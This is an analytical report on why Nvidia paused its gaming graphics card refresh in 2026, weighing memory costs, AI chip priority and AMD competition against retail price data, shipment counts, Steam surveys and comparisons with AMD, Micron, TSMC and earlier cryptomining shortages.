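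Nvidia denied that it had discontinued the RTX 5090. Lilly (2026) reported in *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?* that Jeff Fisher, the senior vice president in charge of Nvidia's PC business, said the card was still in production. Lilly also reported that high demand and allocations to AI data centers were keeping supplies tight. In EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says RTX 5090 Shipments Will Continue Amid Supply Limits* (2026), Fisher described the card as an important product that Nvidia was working to keep available.

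The rumor continued after the denial. On October 27, HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA* (2026) reported that, according to an unnamed partner, Nvidia was no longer accepting orders for GB202 GPUs with their 32 GB of memory. The card had also disappeared from Nvidia's US store and from the retailer Micro Center, and a cooler maker had no orders for the second quarter of 2027. However, board partners had received no notice that the product was ending.

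Nvidia's October statements left some room for doubt, because a company can keep shipping cards for months after it stops taking orders. On November 10, HardverFokusz.hu reported a more specific reply from Nvidia, which said it was still allocating GB202 chips to board partners. That directly contradicts the unnamed partner's claim.

On this evidence, the RTX 5090 was scarce in the fall of 2026, but Nvidia had not discontinued it. The leaked notice is also less credible because it named the 24 GB RTX 5080 as the replacement, and a month later leakers said Nvidia had scrapped that card. Nvidia may have considered replacing the 5090 and changed its mind, but nobody outside the company has shown that it adopted that plan.

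### Rubin CPX no longer needs GDDR7

For a few months, a new data center chip seemed likely to compete with gaming cards for finished GDDR7. In September 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, an AI accelerator with 128 GB of GDDR7, the same amount as eight RTX 5080s combined. Nvidia expected it to be available at the end of 2026.

Rubin CPX could use this cheaper type of memory because running a language model involves two kinds of work. In the first, called prefill, the system processes the user's whole prompt, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Decode depends much more on memory speed because the system has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token. Nvidia designed Rubin CPX only for prefill and emphasized computing power over memory speed (Patel, Nishball and Chen,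 2025, *Another Giant Leap*).

That September, TrendForce's *CPX and Rubin Integration* predicted that professional cards would still account for most of the new demand for GDDR7 in 2026, and that Rubin CPX would start adding to it at the end of 2026 or in 2027. By early 2026, Digital Today had reported worries that GDDR7 could become a bottleneck and delay Nvidia's consumer cards. It also described a theory that Nvidia would switch Rubin CPX to HBM.

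In March 2026 Nvidia left Rubin CPX out of the product plans it presented at its GTC conference. It replaced the chip with processors based on technology from Groq, a chip startup it had paid $20 billion for a license and staff. These processors rely mainly on built-in memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). PC Gamer relayed a report that suppliers had seen no orders for circuit boards or GDDR7 on the scale Rubin CPX would need, and it considered this possible good news for gamers. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap* described the chip as delayed, with a possible return in 2028.

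Later reports conflict on whether the project is continuing. In September, 李 reported that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo had found that Nvidia was restarting it, with production due in the first quarter of 2027. In November, HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reported that Nvidia had confirmed the chip's cancellation at a supercomputing conference, but no other source supports this. The revived version that Kuo described has 168 GB of HBM4, so Rubin CPX needs no GDDR7 under either account.

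If Kuo is right, gamers may still be worse off than under the original plan. At the wafer ratios used above, 168 GB of HBM4 takes as much factory capacity as about 520 GB of GDDR7, four times what the first design needed.

### Three explanations for the pause

Leaks in January gave three reasons for delaying the Super refresh: demand for AI chips, the cost of memory, and the lack of a new product from AMD. Each could explain the pause on its own, and they lead to different predictions.

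| | Memory cost alone | AI ranked above gaming | Weak competition from AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing cards | Nvidia makes fewer only if buyers refuse higher prices | Nvidia cuts the cards with the lowest profit per gigabyte, even if they sell well | Nvidia has no reason to make fewer |
| New cards | They wait until memory is cheaper or buyers will pay more | They wait even if they would make a profit | They wait until AMD has something new |
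| Prices | They rise with the cost of memory, for AMD's cards too | They rise faster than memory costs because cards are scarce | Nvidia can raise them without a rise in costs |

The missing Super cards fit all three explanations, so their absence doesn't favor any one of them. Higher prices are also weak evidence. In October, HardverFokusz.hu reported that AMD and Nvidia were both raising graphics card prices. Higher memory costs for both companies would explain the increases, but so could a shortage of cards.

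The products Nvidia did release are more useful evidence. In April it used 3 GB chips in a gaming laptop GPU, although professional cards needed the same chips. In July it brought back the RTX 3060 with an older type of memory and a processor from a factory with spare capacity. Both decisions make sense for a company that is short of memory but willing to sell gaming products it can make profitably. They are evidence against a strict rule of putting AI first, and AMD's absence does not explain them.

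The strict version also failed for existing cards. TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumors* had described a halt to RTX 50 production, but Nvidia was still supplying partners in November, even with the RTX 5090, whose die it could sell for far more in a professional card. Nvidia may still follow a milder ranking, making fewer gaming cards without ending any model. That would closely match what happened, but it is much harder to disprove.

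Weak competition explains the delay least. In *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 “SUPER” GPU Delay Linked To 3 Factors*, Mujtaba reported that AMD had moved its next gaming GPUs to 2027, but doubted that this was a valid reason. Mujtaba argued that Nvidia competes mainly with its own older cards and had already faced complaints about the RTX 50 series' limited memory. For example, regardless of what AMD does, a player with an RTX 4070 has little reason to buy another 12 GB card.

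AMD buys memory in the same market, so its delay may be another result of the shortage rather than a separate cause. A rival's launch could still have forced Nvidia to accept a lower profit on the Super cards, so AMD's absence probably made it easier for Nvidia to delay them. The best test of this will come in 2027, if AMD launches its new cards while memory is still expensive.

The effect of memory cost is hard to separate from that of Nvidia's priority on AI, because the price Nvidia pays for GDDR7 reflects what AI buyers will pay for the same wafers. That price could give Nvidia a reason to drop a 24 GB gaming card even if its managers didn't consider AI more important.

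This does not hold if Nvidia has long contracts at prices below the current market. For example, memory that costs Nvidia $10 per gigabyte under an old contract may be worth $20 in another product. A gaming card could then look profitable in the accounts, but managers would still have to decide whether to use the memory for it. Nvidia has contracts with all three big memory makers but has not published the contract prices.

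Nvidia's priority for AI products is probably the better explanation for its original decision, and cost the better explanation for why it kept to that decision. In December 2025, according to The Information's sources, Nvidia's managers told employees and suppliers that AI chips had priority for memory. This is the only direct account of the decision, and it supports the view that Nvidia deliberately ranked AI first. By the third quarter of 2026, Rubin CPX was no longer due to use GDDR7, and demand for that memory was disappointing. If the main obstacle had been AI products taking finished GDDR7, Nvidia should then have been able to launch the Super cards. It did not, and a board partner blamed the price of the chips.

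### What gaming is worth beyond its profit

The calculation leaves out anything a gaming card earns Nvidia later or in another part of its business. If those benefits are large, Nvidia could be right to give gaming more memory than profit per gigabyte alone justifies.

Nvidia's software is the best example, because people who learn CUDA on a gaming card may later ask their employers for Nvidia hardware. When Nvidia first announced Rubin CPX, it counted more than 6 million developers and nearly 6,000 CUDA applications. It did not say how many of those developers started on GeForce, a figure needed to test this argument.

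Gaming also helps pay for designs that Nvidia shares between its markets, and Nvidia can use GB202 dies with too many faults for the RTX PRO 6000 in gaming cards. Gaming once brought in half of Nvidia's revenue, but it now brings in about 4% and pays for much less of the research. Nvidia still saves money by using the imperfect dies.

The third benefit is protection if AI spending falls. Nvidia depends on a few customers that are spending very fast, some with its help. It has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI laboratories, and Kress expected labs that need Nvidia's financial support to provide about a quarter of its business in FY28. If their money ran out, Nvidia would still have millions of gamers whose purchases don't depend on AI budgets.

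Gaming is now too small to replace much of the revenue Nvidia would lose in a data center slump. A 4% fall in data center sales would cost Nvidia about as much as its whole gaming business probably brings in. Gaming could still soften a slump by using some of the processor wafers and memory that Nvidia has promised to buy. It would also give the company a known brand and shops that stock its products, from which it could rebuild.

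Nvidia's executives have said little about this. Fisher defended only one product, the RTX 5090, and considered demand for 32 GB cards stable, according to HardverFokusz.hu. In the August investor call, Kress described Nvidia's technology as "fungible for every model and workload", but the prepared remarks did not mention gaming. In an answer about open AI models, Huang treated the PC as another place to run AI, saying that Nvidia's architecture was "in PCs and edge devices like DGX Spark, which is doing great". On November 12, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned and that Kress, its finance chief, would serve as interim chief executive, a change unrelated to the gaming pause.

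None of these benefits depends on a new graphics card every year. CUDA runs on old GeForce cards as well as new ones, so a student can learn it on an RTX 3060 from 2021. Nvidia shares designs between markets when it develops a new architecture, about every two years, and a refresh adds almost nothing new to share. To keep gaming as a hedge, Nvidia needs loyal customers and working relationships with board partners, and both can survive a year without new cards.

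They could suffer if good cards stayed unaffordable for several years. Under the assumptions above, Nvidia gives up about $235 of profit each time it puts 16 GB of memory into an RTX 5080 instead of a professional card it could have sold. If one buyer in 50 became a CUDA developer, that developer would have to bring Nvidia almost $12,000 in later profit to make up for the profit lost on all 50 cards. This is plausible for someone who ends up choosing equipment for a data center, but unlikely for someone who writes a few programs at university.

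A student who wants to run AI models at home needs plenty of memory at a low price, which makes the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti an obvious choice. But it does worst in Lin's ranking because it brings in less revenue per gigabyte than any other card that Tom's Hardware compared. If Nvidia followed the ranking strictly, it would save the most memory by cutting the card most useful to future developers.

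## What happened to graphics card prices and sales

Graphics card prices rose moderately in the first half of 2026 and then steeply from August. Card makers shipped about 8% more desktop cards in the first nine months of the year than in the same months of 2025, and shipments fell only in the third quarter.

### Prices in the shops

The hardware site TechSpot looks for the cheapest in-stock card of each model in each of ten countries. A bargain at one shop can set the figure, so most people pay more, but the method stays the same from month to month. The table shows US prices. The figures for November, April and July come from TechSpot (2026), and those for February and August come from an update about six weeks later by TechSpot (2026).

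| | RTX 5060 Ti 16 GB | RTX 5070 | RTX 5080 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch price | $429 | $549 | $999 | $1,999 |
| November 2025 | $400 | $480 | $980 | $2,500 |
| February 2026 | $500 | $550 | $1,400 | $3,500 |
| April 2026 | $500 | $630 | $1,300 | $3,700 |
| July 2026 | $570 | $600 | $1,250 | $3,980 |
| August 2026 | $730 | $800 | $1,550 | $4,900 |

In November 2025, $1,000 was enough to buy an RTX 5080. By August 2026, even the less powerful RTX 5070 Ti started at $1,050.

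Prices were lowest in November 2025, so comparisons with that month make the later rise look larger. The RTX 50 cards were also expensive when they were new. AleksandarK reported in *Latest AMD and NVIDIA GPUs Are Losing the MSRP Battle* that the RTX 5070 was selling for around $700 in the spring of 2025, well before the memory shortage.

Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026) used median prices at the retailer Newegg, which Tom's Hardware had collected. By that measure, the RTX 5090 already cost $4,300 in June. These medians are hard to compare with TechSpot's figures, which are the lowest prices in the whole country. In August, Newegg's median price for the RTX 5080 was $1,500, less than TechSpot's lowest price, presumably because the two sites checked on different days of a month when prices were changing quickly.

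Between April and July, graphics card prices hardly changed, except for the RTX 5090's, even though the price of DDR5 had more than quadrupled over eight months. Retailers told TechSpot that they were still selling cards they had bought months earlier. Their cost for a 16 GB GeForce card had just risen 10% to 15%, and some board partners warned that prices could eventually rise by as much as 40%. TechSpot also relayed a rumor that Nvidia had raised the price of the bundles of GPU and memory it sells to board partners. If that is true, at least some partners were still getting their memory from Nvidia in July, as Gigabyte's chief executive had said in January.

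Shop prices began to reflect the higher costs in August. Across all ten countries, GeForce cards cost 19% more than in July and AMD's Radeon cards 11% more. Prices rose another 7% in September, and by the end of October they had risen 35% over three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). That implies a rise of about 10% in October alone.

In September the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, disappeared from US online shops and resellers asked up to $9,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. Buyers who wanted a high-end card were left with the RTX 5080, which by October 29 cost as much as the RTX 5090 had at launch (Stockton, 2026, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*). The RTX 5090 returned to Newegg in mid-November in 21 versions, but the cheapest cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's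 *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*.

### How much of the increase was memory?

If memory costs were the only cause, each card's price should have risen roughly in proportion to its memory. TechSpot noticed that much of the GeForce range followed this pattern in August. Dividing each US price increase by the card's gigabytes of memory shows which cards don't fit.

| Card | Memory | August price above launch price | Increase per gigabyte |
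|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | $151 | $19 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 8 GB | 8 GB | $121 | $15 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16 GB | 16 GB | $301 | $19 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $251 | $21 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $301 | $19 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $551 | $34 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $2,901 | $91 |

The prices of the first five cards rose by $15 to $21 per gigabyte of memory. TechSpot had earlier estimated that a tripling of GDDR7 prices would add at least $250 to a 16 GB card and about $200 to a 12 GB one, close to the actual increases. At $20 per gigabyte, memory would account for about $640 of the increase for the RTX 5090, which TechSpot no longer considers a gaming card. The other $2,260 or so must have come from scarcity and from buyers who want the card for AI and will pay far more than most gamers.

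The RTX 5070 Ti fit the pattern in August but not in February. By February, its lowest US price had risen $270 in three months, while the RTX 5070 had risen about $70 and the 8 GB cards about $40. TechSpot concluded that memory costs could not explain the difference. It reported that Nvidia had sharply cut production of the RTX 5070 Ti, and retailers described dwindling stock and very small deliveries. Nvidia had denied ending the model but had not denied cutting production. Scarcity probably raised this card's price first, and rising memory costs then brought the others up to a similar premium.

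Players also paid much more for extra memory. The 16 GB version of the RTX 5060 Ti cost $50 more than the 8 GB version at launch and $230 more in August. This weakens the idea that Nvidia held back the Super cards because gamers would not pay for more memory, though the price doesn't show how many would have paid it.

### Shipments and market shares

Jon Peddie Research (JPR) publishes the most widely quoted count of desktop graphics cards, which it calls add-in boards. It counts cards when they enter the sales channel, meaning distributors, shops and PC builders, rather than when players buy them. If shops order a million cards in June and sell only 800,000, the count is still a million, and shops order fewer cards later because of the surplus. The count excludes laptops and cannot separate an RTX 5090 bought for games from one that ends up in an AI server.

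| Quarter | Cards shipped (million) | Nvidia | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 11.6 | 94% | 6% | Under 1% |
| Q3 2025 | 12.0 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Q4 2025 | 11.5 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Q1 2026 | 11.8 | About 90% | 8% | 1% |
| Q2 2026 | 12.5 | 90% | About 8% | About 2% |
| Q3 2026 | 11.2 | 89% | 9% | 2% |

The 2025 market shares appear in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Discrete GPU Market Share Swells To 94%* (2025), TechSpot (2025) and TweakTown's *NVIDIA and GeForce RTX has 94% of the discrete GPU market*. Makers shipped only about 9.2 million cards in the first quarter of 2025, when the RTX 50 series was just arriving, which helps explain why 2026 shipments look so strong by comparison.

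JPR's totals don't always agree. KitGuru's *Jon Peddie Research report highlights sluggish Q1 for PC market* (2026) gave 11.8 million cards for the first quarter of 2026, a fall of 0.6%, which is correct only if JPR had raised its figure for the previous quarter to about 11.9 million. For the second quarter, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reported a larger rise than the 5.9% calculated from the published totals. The direction is the same either way, but differences of a few hundred thousand cards mean little.

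Graphics card shipments reached 12.5 million in the second quarter, the most since early 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*. This happened during the pause, when prices were high. Peddie thought people were hurrying to buy before cards became even more expensive. Desktop processor shipments fell to 14 million, and Tom's Hardware took the high number of cards per processor as a sign that most cards went to gamers upgrading their PCs.

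Retailers gave TechSpot a different account in July, saying that high prices had slowed sales and that cards were staying on shelves longer. Both accounts could be partly right, because shops had a reason to stock up before the next price increase. If they did, some of the sales in the record quarter were cards that shops had not yet sold to customers.

Either kind of early buying would reduce later sales, and shipments fell 9.9% in the third quarter, to 11.2 million. They normally rise by 13.6% in that quarter, which would have brought them to about 14 million. In *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, Peddie (2026) attributed the fall to high prices, purchases that buyers had brought forward, cautious PC makers and tighter GPU supply. Peddie also named the pause as a cause, saying that "no product launches stimulated replacement demand".

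Multiplying total card shipments by Nvidia's share gives a rough check on the rumored production cuts of 15% to 40%. About 11.2 million cards with Nvidia GPUs entered the channel in the second quarter of 2026, around 3% more than a year earlier. About 10 million did in the third quarter, roughly 10% fewer. A large cut could have taken a while to show up in shipments if board partners were using up GPUs they already had, but a 40% cut lasting through the first half of the year seems inconsistent with these numbers.

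Forecasters have misjudged this market too. Early in 2026 they expected shipments to fall by nearly 10% over the year, but that would now require makers to ship fewer than 5 million cards in the last quarter. JPR has since become more pessimistic about later years, forecasting in November that shipments would fall from 44.8 million cards in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028.

### What players own

Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, surveys its users' hardware every month. Taking part is voluntary, and the survey covers graphics cards in use, including those in laptops and those bought years ago. It is the best public source on what players own, but it is unreliable for tracking changes from one month to the next.

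In September 2026 the RTX 5070 was the most common GPU on Steam, in 5.86% of systems (Murtaza, 2026, *The RTX 5070 is now the most popular GPU on Steam*). A month later its share was only 3.78%, level with the RTX 3060 from 2021 (Schroth, 2026, *November Steam Survey*). The drop was too large for one month to come from players replacing their cards. Lilly (2026, *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal*) attributed it to which regions took part in the survey, and Schroth tracks the share of users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese for the same reason. In November the RTX 5070 was narrowly ahead again, with 3.68% of systems (TechPowerUp, 2026, *Steam Hardware Survey*).

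Each card's share of systems is more informative than the changes in that share. More than a year and a half after the RTX 50 series arrived, its most popular model was about as common as a mid-range card from two generations earlier. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) presents the November result as a sign of a successful change of generation. That interpretation is generous, since fewer than one system in 25 contains the card.

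The same survey found 8 GB of graphics memory in 35% of systems, 12 GB in 21%, 16 GB in 17% and 24 GB in just over 2%. The share with 8 GB had grown since October and the share with 16 GB had shrunk. A one-month change could be noise, but we would expect this pattern if high prices were steering people to cards with less memory. *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026) lists three ways manufacturers may respond to expensive memory: keep memory sizes steady for longer, change card configurations, or raise prices. If they keep sizes steady, game developers will have to go on designing for 8 GB cards.

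### What AMD and Intel did

AMD released new cards in 2026, despite the leak suggesting it would not. The Radeon RX 9070 GRE came out between April and July at $550, the same launch price as the RX 9070, though TechSpot measured it as 17% slower. The cheaper RX 9050, which TechSpot liked even less, came out by August. Neither competed with Nvidia's faster cards.

AMD benefited more from its older models, because their prices rose less. The RX 9070 XT, which launched at $599, cost $750 in the US in August. Nvidia's competing RTX 5070 Ti was meant to cost 25% more than the RX 9070 XT, but across the ten countries it cost 42% more in July and 50% more in August. TechSpot advised readers who had to buy a card to choose a Radeon.

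Few buyers switched to AMD, at least by Jon Peddie Research's count. AMD's share rose from 5% at the end of 2025 to 9% in the third quarter of 2026, which is still only about a million cards a quarter. TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* (2026) suggested that AMD made much of this gain because Nvidia's GPUs were so hard to get.

Memory costs also affected AMD, but later and to a lesser extent. TechSpot attributed the smaller price increases to AMD's different profit margins and its cards' use of GDDR6, the older type of memory. Even so, most of AMD's 16 GB cards cost $100 to $150 more in August than at launch. By November, TechSpot reported that Radeon prices were rising faster.

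Intel had even less to offer. Its Arc B580, launched at $249, cost $310 in August, about the same as an RTX 5050. The cheaper B570 was so scarce that some countries had only one or two listings. Intel's share of about 2% amounts to some 200,000 cards a quarter.

### Less supply or less demand?

Prices and unit sales are more informative together than separately. Both normally fall when buyers lose interest and rise when buyers rush in. When supply shrinks or costs go up, prices rise and unit sales fall.

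Shops, at least, seem to have rushed to buy cards in the second quarter. In the third, prices jumped while shipments dropped, which suggests that supply fell. Demand may have weakened too, as Peddie believes, but weaker demand alone would have made cards cheaper. Some did get cheaper earlier in the year. The 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti fell from $390 in April to $360 in July, below its launch price, and TechSpot blamed a lack of interest in that model.

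The supply of graphics cards can shrink in two ways. When memory costs more, board partners offer fewer cards at any given price, even if Nvidia sells them every GPU they ask for. The cards stay in stock, but their prices rise by roughly the increase in memory costs, as with most of the range in August. Nvidia may also deliver fewer GPUs than partners order. Cards then sell out and their prices rise well beyond the increase in memory costs, as happened with the RTX 5070 Ti in February and the RTX 5090 in the fall.

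Retail sales and weeks of stock in shops would show how much of the third-quarter fall came from weaker demand, and comparing board partners' orders with Nvidia's deliveries would show how much came from rationing. Peddie describes the partners as competing for memory while trying to protect their margins, so they have good reason to keep their orders private.

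## Earlier shortages and other chipmakers

Nvidia launched new gaming cards during both previous graphics card shortages, in 2017–18 and 2020–22, so a shortage alone doesn't explain why it launched none in 2026. Other chipmakers went through the same AI boom, and not all of them cut back on consumer products.

### When miners bought the gaming cards

Cryptocurrency miners caused much of the 2017–18 shortage. Miners run calculations that verify transactions in a digital currency and receive new coins in return. GPUs were good at the calculations behind Ethereum, one of the largest currencies, so miners bought GeForce cards from the same shops as gamers, often in bulk. Mining boomed again from late 2020. At the same time, people stuck at home in the pandemic were buying gaming PCs, and factories could not keep up with orders for many kinds of chips.

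Nvidia kept releasing new cards during earlier shortages. It released the GTX 1070 Ti in November 2017 and the first RTX 20 cards in September 2018. The RTX 3080 sold out at launch in September 2020, but Nvidia still added the RTX 3060 in February 2021, the RTX 3080 Ti that June and the RTX 3050 in January 2022. Nvidia also kept releasing cards when memory became more expensive, with DRAM contract prices roughly doubling between the middle of 2016 and the end of 2017.

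In mining booms, miners bought the same cards as gamers, but in 2026 the buyers competing with gamers mostly wanted a different product. Suppose Nvidia has enough memory for 100 gaming cards. If miners buy 40, gamers get 60, and Nvidia still sells 100 gaming cards and would benefit from selling more. If Nvidia instead uses the memory from 40 gaming cards to make professional cards for AI companies, gamers again get 60, but every extra gaming card would take memory from a product that earns more. A new gaming card in 2026 would therefore have competed with Nvidia's own AI products for parts.

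Nvidia's gaming revenue rose 36% in fiscal 2018 and more than doubled between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2022, while gamers complained that they could not find a card. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, gaming revenue probably fell from a year earlier.

Gamers eventually got some of the miners' cards, which miners sold used when cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2018 and again when Ethereum stopped relying on mining in September 2022. Large AI accelerators have no video outputs and need server equipment, so a collapse in AI spending would not bring gamers a similar supply of cheap used cards. It would free factory capacity for new gaming cards, but those would take longer to reach gamers. The RTX 5090, at the top of the gaming range, is an exception. Some AI buyers want the card itself, so the market for it in 2026 looked a lot like a mining boom.

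Nvidia had tried to steer cryptocurrency miners away from gaming cards. In February 2021 it limited the RTX 3060 to about half its normal speed when mining Ethereum, and announced separate mining cards with no video outputs. The mining cards brought in about $550 million in fiscal 2022, less than 5% of gaming revenue. Unlike AI buyers, miners never became a big enough market to justify their own chips.

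Nvidia also brought back an old card during the earlier shortage. In December 2021 it released a new version of the RTX 2060, a 2019 model, with 12 GB of memory, up from 6 GB. When the RTX 3060 returned in 2026, it had the same 12 GB as before. Nvidia was probably not very short of memory in 2021 if it could double the amount on a budget card, so shortages of other parts must have limited production more.

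Gaming still brought in about half of Nvidia's revenue in those years, so a year without new cards would have been much riskier. By 2026, gaming's share had shrunk and AI buyers had replaced miners. Both changes made a pause more attractive, but two earlier shortages are too few to show how much each contributed.

### The SEC order on mining sales

Nvidia counted miners' spending as gaming revenue because they bought ordinary GeForce cards. In May 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced a settlement with Nvidia. The SEC found that Nvidia had reported strong growth in gaming in two quarterly reports for FY18 without disclosing that mining was a significant cause.

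The SEC said Nvidia had information showing the effect of mining. Nvidia had also told investors that mining was raising sales in other parts of its business, which gave the impression that gaming was largely unaffected. According to an extract from the order in NYU Law's enforcement database, the omission was in the part of the filings where managers have to explain the company's results. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty, about a thousandth of its gaming revenue for that year, without admitting or denying the findings.

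Investors needed to know because miners were less dependable customers than gamers. They bought cards only while coin prices made mining profitable. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell in FY20, after the mining boom had ended.

The order is also some of the best evidence of how Nvidia's managers thought about gamers in an earlier shortage. According to ZDNet's *SEC issues Nvidia $5.5m fine over inadequate cryptomining disclosures*, the SEC found that senior managers had privately wanted to "capture the cryptomining demand" while protecting the gaming business. In 2025, according to The Information, managers gave AI chips priority over gaming. The evidence for the 2025 decision is weaker, because it comes from unnamed sources rather than a regulator's investigation. But if both accounts are right, managers who had once tried to serve new buyers without hurting gaming were now willing to put AI buyers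 ahead of gamers.

Some GeForce cards again go to buyers who don't play games, and outsiders know less about these sales than they did in 2017 because Nvidia no longer publishes a gaming figure. AMD still publishes one, as Mujtaba pointed out in *NVIDIA Moves Gaming Segment Under “Edge Computing”, Posts 29% Revenue Growth*. Nvidia does now tell investors what is driving Edge Computing sales, the sort of explanation the SEC had found missing, so the lack of a gaming figure doesn't mean it has repeated its earlier mistake.

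### Micron closes Crucial

On December 3, 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory and storage drives to consumers for 29 years. It would keep shipping Crucial products to shops until the end of February 2026 and continue to honor warranties. Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, said the company was leaving "to improve supply and support for our larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments". The Tom's Hardware article *Micron is killing Crucial SSDs and memory in AI pivot* predicted that the freed capacity would go to HBM, server memory and storage drives for businesses.

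Micron is the clearest case of a chipmaker choosing AI customers over consumers. It had more freedom than Nvidia because it decided which customers would get its chips, while Nvidia had to buy its memory from others. A named Micron executive also gave the company's reason publicly, so this account doesn't rely on leaks.

The announcement gave no revenue figure for Crucial, so its share of Micron's business is unknown. Consumers who can no longer buy Crucial modules may still get Micron memory in other products, such as new laptops, because Micron still supplies PC makers and makes GDDR7 for graphics cards.

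CRN Asia's *Crucial's 29-year run ends as Micron pivots entirely to enterprise memory* said the closure would leave only Samsung and SK Hynix in consumer DRAM. That goes too far, because Micron sells to PC makers and several smaller Asian companies make DRAM. Closing the brand reduces consumer supply only to the extent that Micron sends the chips to data centers or uses the wafers for something else.

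Micron could reverse its exit from Crucial without building anything, since Crucial products used the same kinds of chips as the rest of its range. But it would have to win back space in shops and hire a new team, because it planned to move Crucial's staff into other vacancies. Micron might not bother for a brand it had already begun to trim. It dropped Ballistix, Crucial's memory line for gamers, in 2022, according to Vortez's *Micron announces exit from Crucial consumer business*. Memory makers were then heading into a glut, so AI demand can't be the only reason Micron lost interest in selling to gamers.

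### AMD kept its gaming products but sold less

AMD is the chipmaker most similar to Nvidia. It sells gaming GPUs and AI accelerators, has TSMC make its most advanced chips, and depends on the same memory market. Its other large business is processors for PCs and servers.

The table shows how AMD's revenue changed in a year, in billions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from Constellation Research and the 2026 figures from Blackwood (2026), *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*. The 2026 figure for embedded chips, which go into machines such as robots and medical devices, is total revenue minus the other lines.

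| Business | Q3 2025 | Share | Q3 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 4.3 | 47% | 8.5 | 64% |
| Client (PC processors) | 2.8 | 30% | 2.9 | 22% |
| Gaming | 1.3 | 14% | 0.8 | 6% |
| Embedded | 0.9 | 9% | 1.1 | 8% |

Gaming revenue fell 40% from an unusually strong quarter in 2025, when it had risen 181% from the year before. The 2026 figure was still about two-thirds higher than in the same quarter of 2024.

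Graphics cards make up less than half of AMD's gaming business, which also includes the main chips in Sony's PlayStation 5 and Microsoft's Xbox Series consoles. AMD (2026) blamed these "semi-custom" products for a 31% fall in gaming revenue in the second quarter. Graphics sales also fell in the third quarter, according to TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026). Both consoles came out in November 2020, and console sales usually decline at that age even when memory is cheap.

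AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors that higher component prices had made PCs and consoles more expensive and slowed their sales. By this account, AMD's customers bought less, partly because AI companies had driven up the price of memory, and AMD itself didn't cut gaming. Su has an interest in blaming the market, but AMD's product launches support her explanation.

Although AMD has a large AI business, it expanded sales of a graphics card, the Radeon RX 9070 GRE, from China to the rest of the world in the second quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, it launched a new gaming processor, the Ryzen 7700X3D, and promised to support its current processor socket through 2029, so that owners can upgrade without replacing the motherboard.

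AMD's launch was easier than Nvidia's would have been. AMD was making the RX 9070 GRE more widely available, and that card has 12 GB of memory, compared with 16 GB on the RX 9070, and uses older GDDR6 chips. Nvidia's Super refresh would have needed more memory per card, and of a scarcer type. The contrast reflects differences between the two products more than how much each company cares about gamers.

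AMD's gaming revenue fell 31% in the quarter that ended in June, despite its new cards. Nvidia's probably fell by no more than 16% in the quarter that ended in July. Console chips account for much of the difference, so the figures can't show whether Nvidia lost anything by pausing.

AMD has a financial reason to favor data centers. In the third quarter of 2026, its data center business earned an operating profit of 34 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with 15 cents for client and gaming combined. A year earlier, the figures were 25 cents and 21 cents. Both changes make it harder to justify spending on the next gaming chip.

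AMD's leaders expect the shift to continue. Su forecast that total revenue would grow more than 80% in 2027, and Jean Hu, the finance chief, said data centers would provide more than 80% of it. AMD's 2026 revenue should be about $52 billion if it meets its fourth-quarter forecast of around $17 billion. Growth of 80% would take that to $94 billion, of which a fifth, or $19 billion, would come from businesses other than data centers. Those businesses already had revenue of about $19 billion a year at their third-quarter 2026 rate. So under this forecast, AMD's consumer and embedded businesses could stay roughly the same size while their share of revenue shrinks.

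### TSMC makes more phone chips than its percentages suggest

TSMC once depended on smartphones. In the first quarter of 2022, high-performance computing (HPC) chips brought in 41% of its revenue and phone chips 40%, the first time HPC had led, according to Counterpoint Research's *TSMC’s Quarterly High-performance Computing Sales Surpass Smartphones for First Time* (2022). Nvidia's data center revenue overtook its gaming revenue at almost the same time and has stayed higher since.

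AI explains only part of TSMC's change. The HPC category covers PCs, tablets and game consoles as well as servers, according to TSMC's annual report for 2022, so it includes both GeForce chips and AI accelerators. Counterpoint Research thought TSMC's biggest HPC customer in 2021 was Apple, which needed processors for its Macs and iPads. The large gap between HPC and phones opened later.

| Period | HPC | Smartphones |
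|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 41% | 39% |
| 2024 | 51% | 35% |
| 2025 | 58% | 29% |
| Q2 2026 | 66% | 22% |
| Q3 2026 | 68% | 21% |

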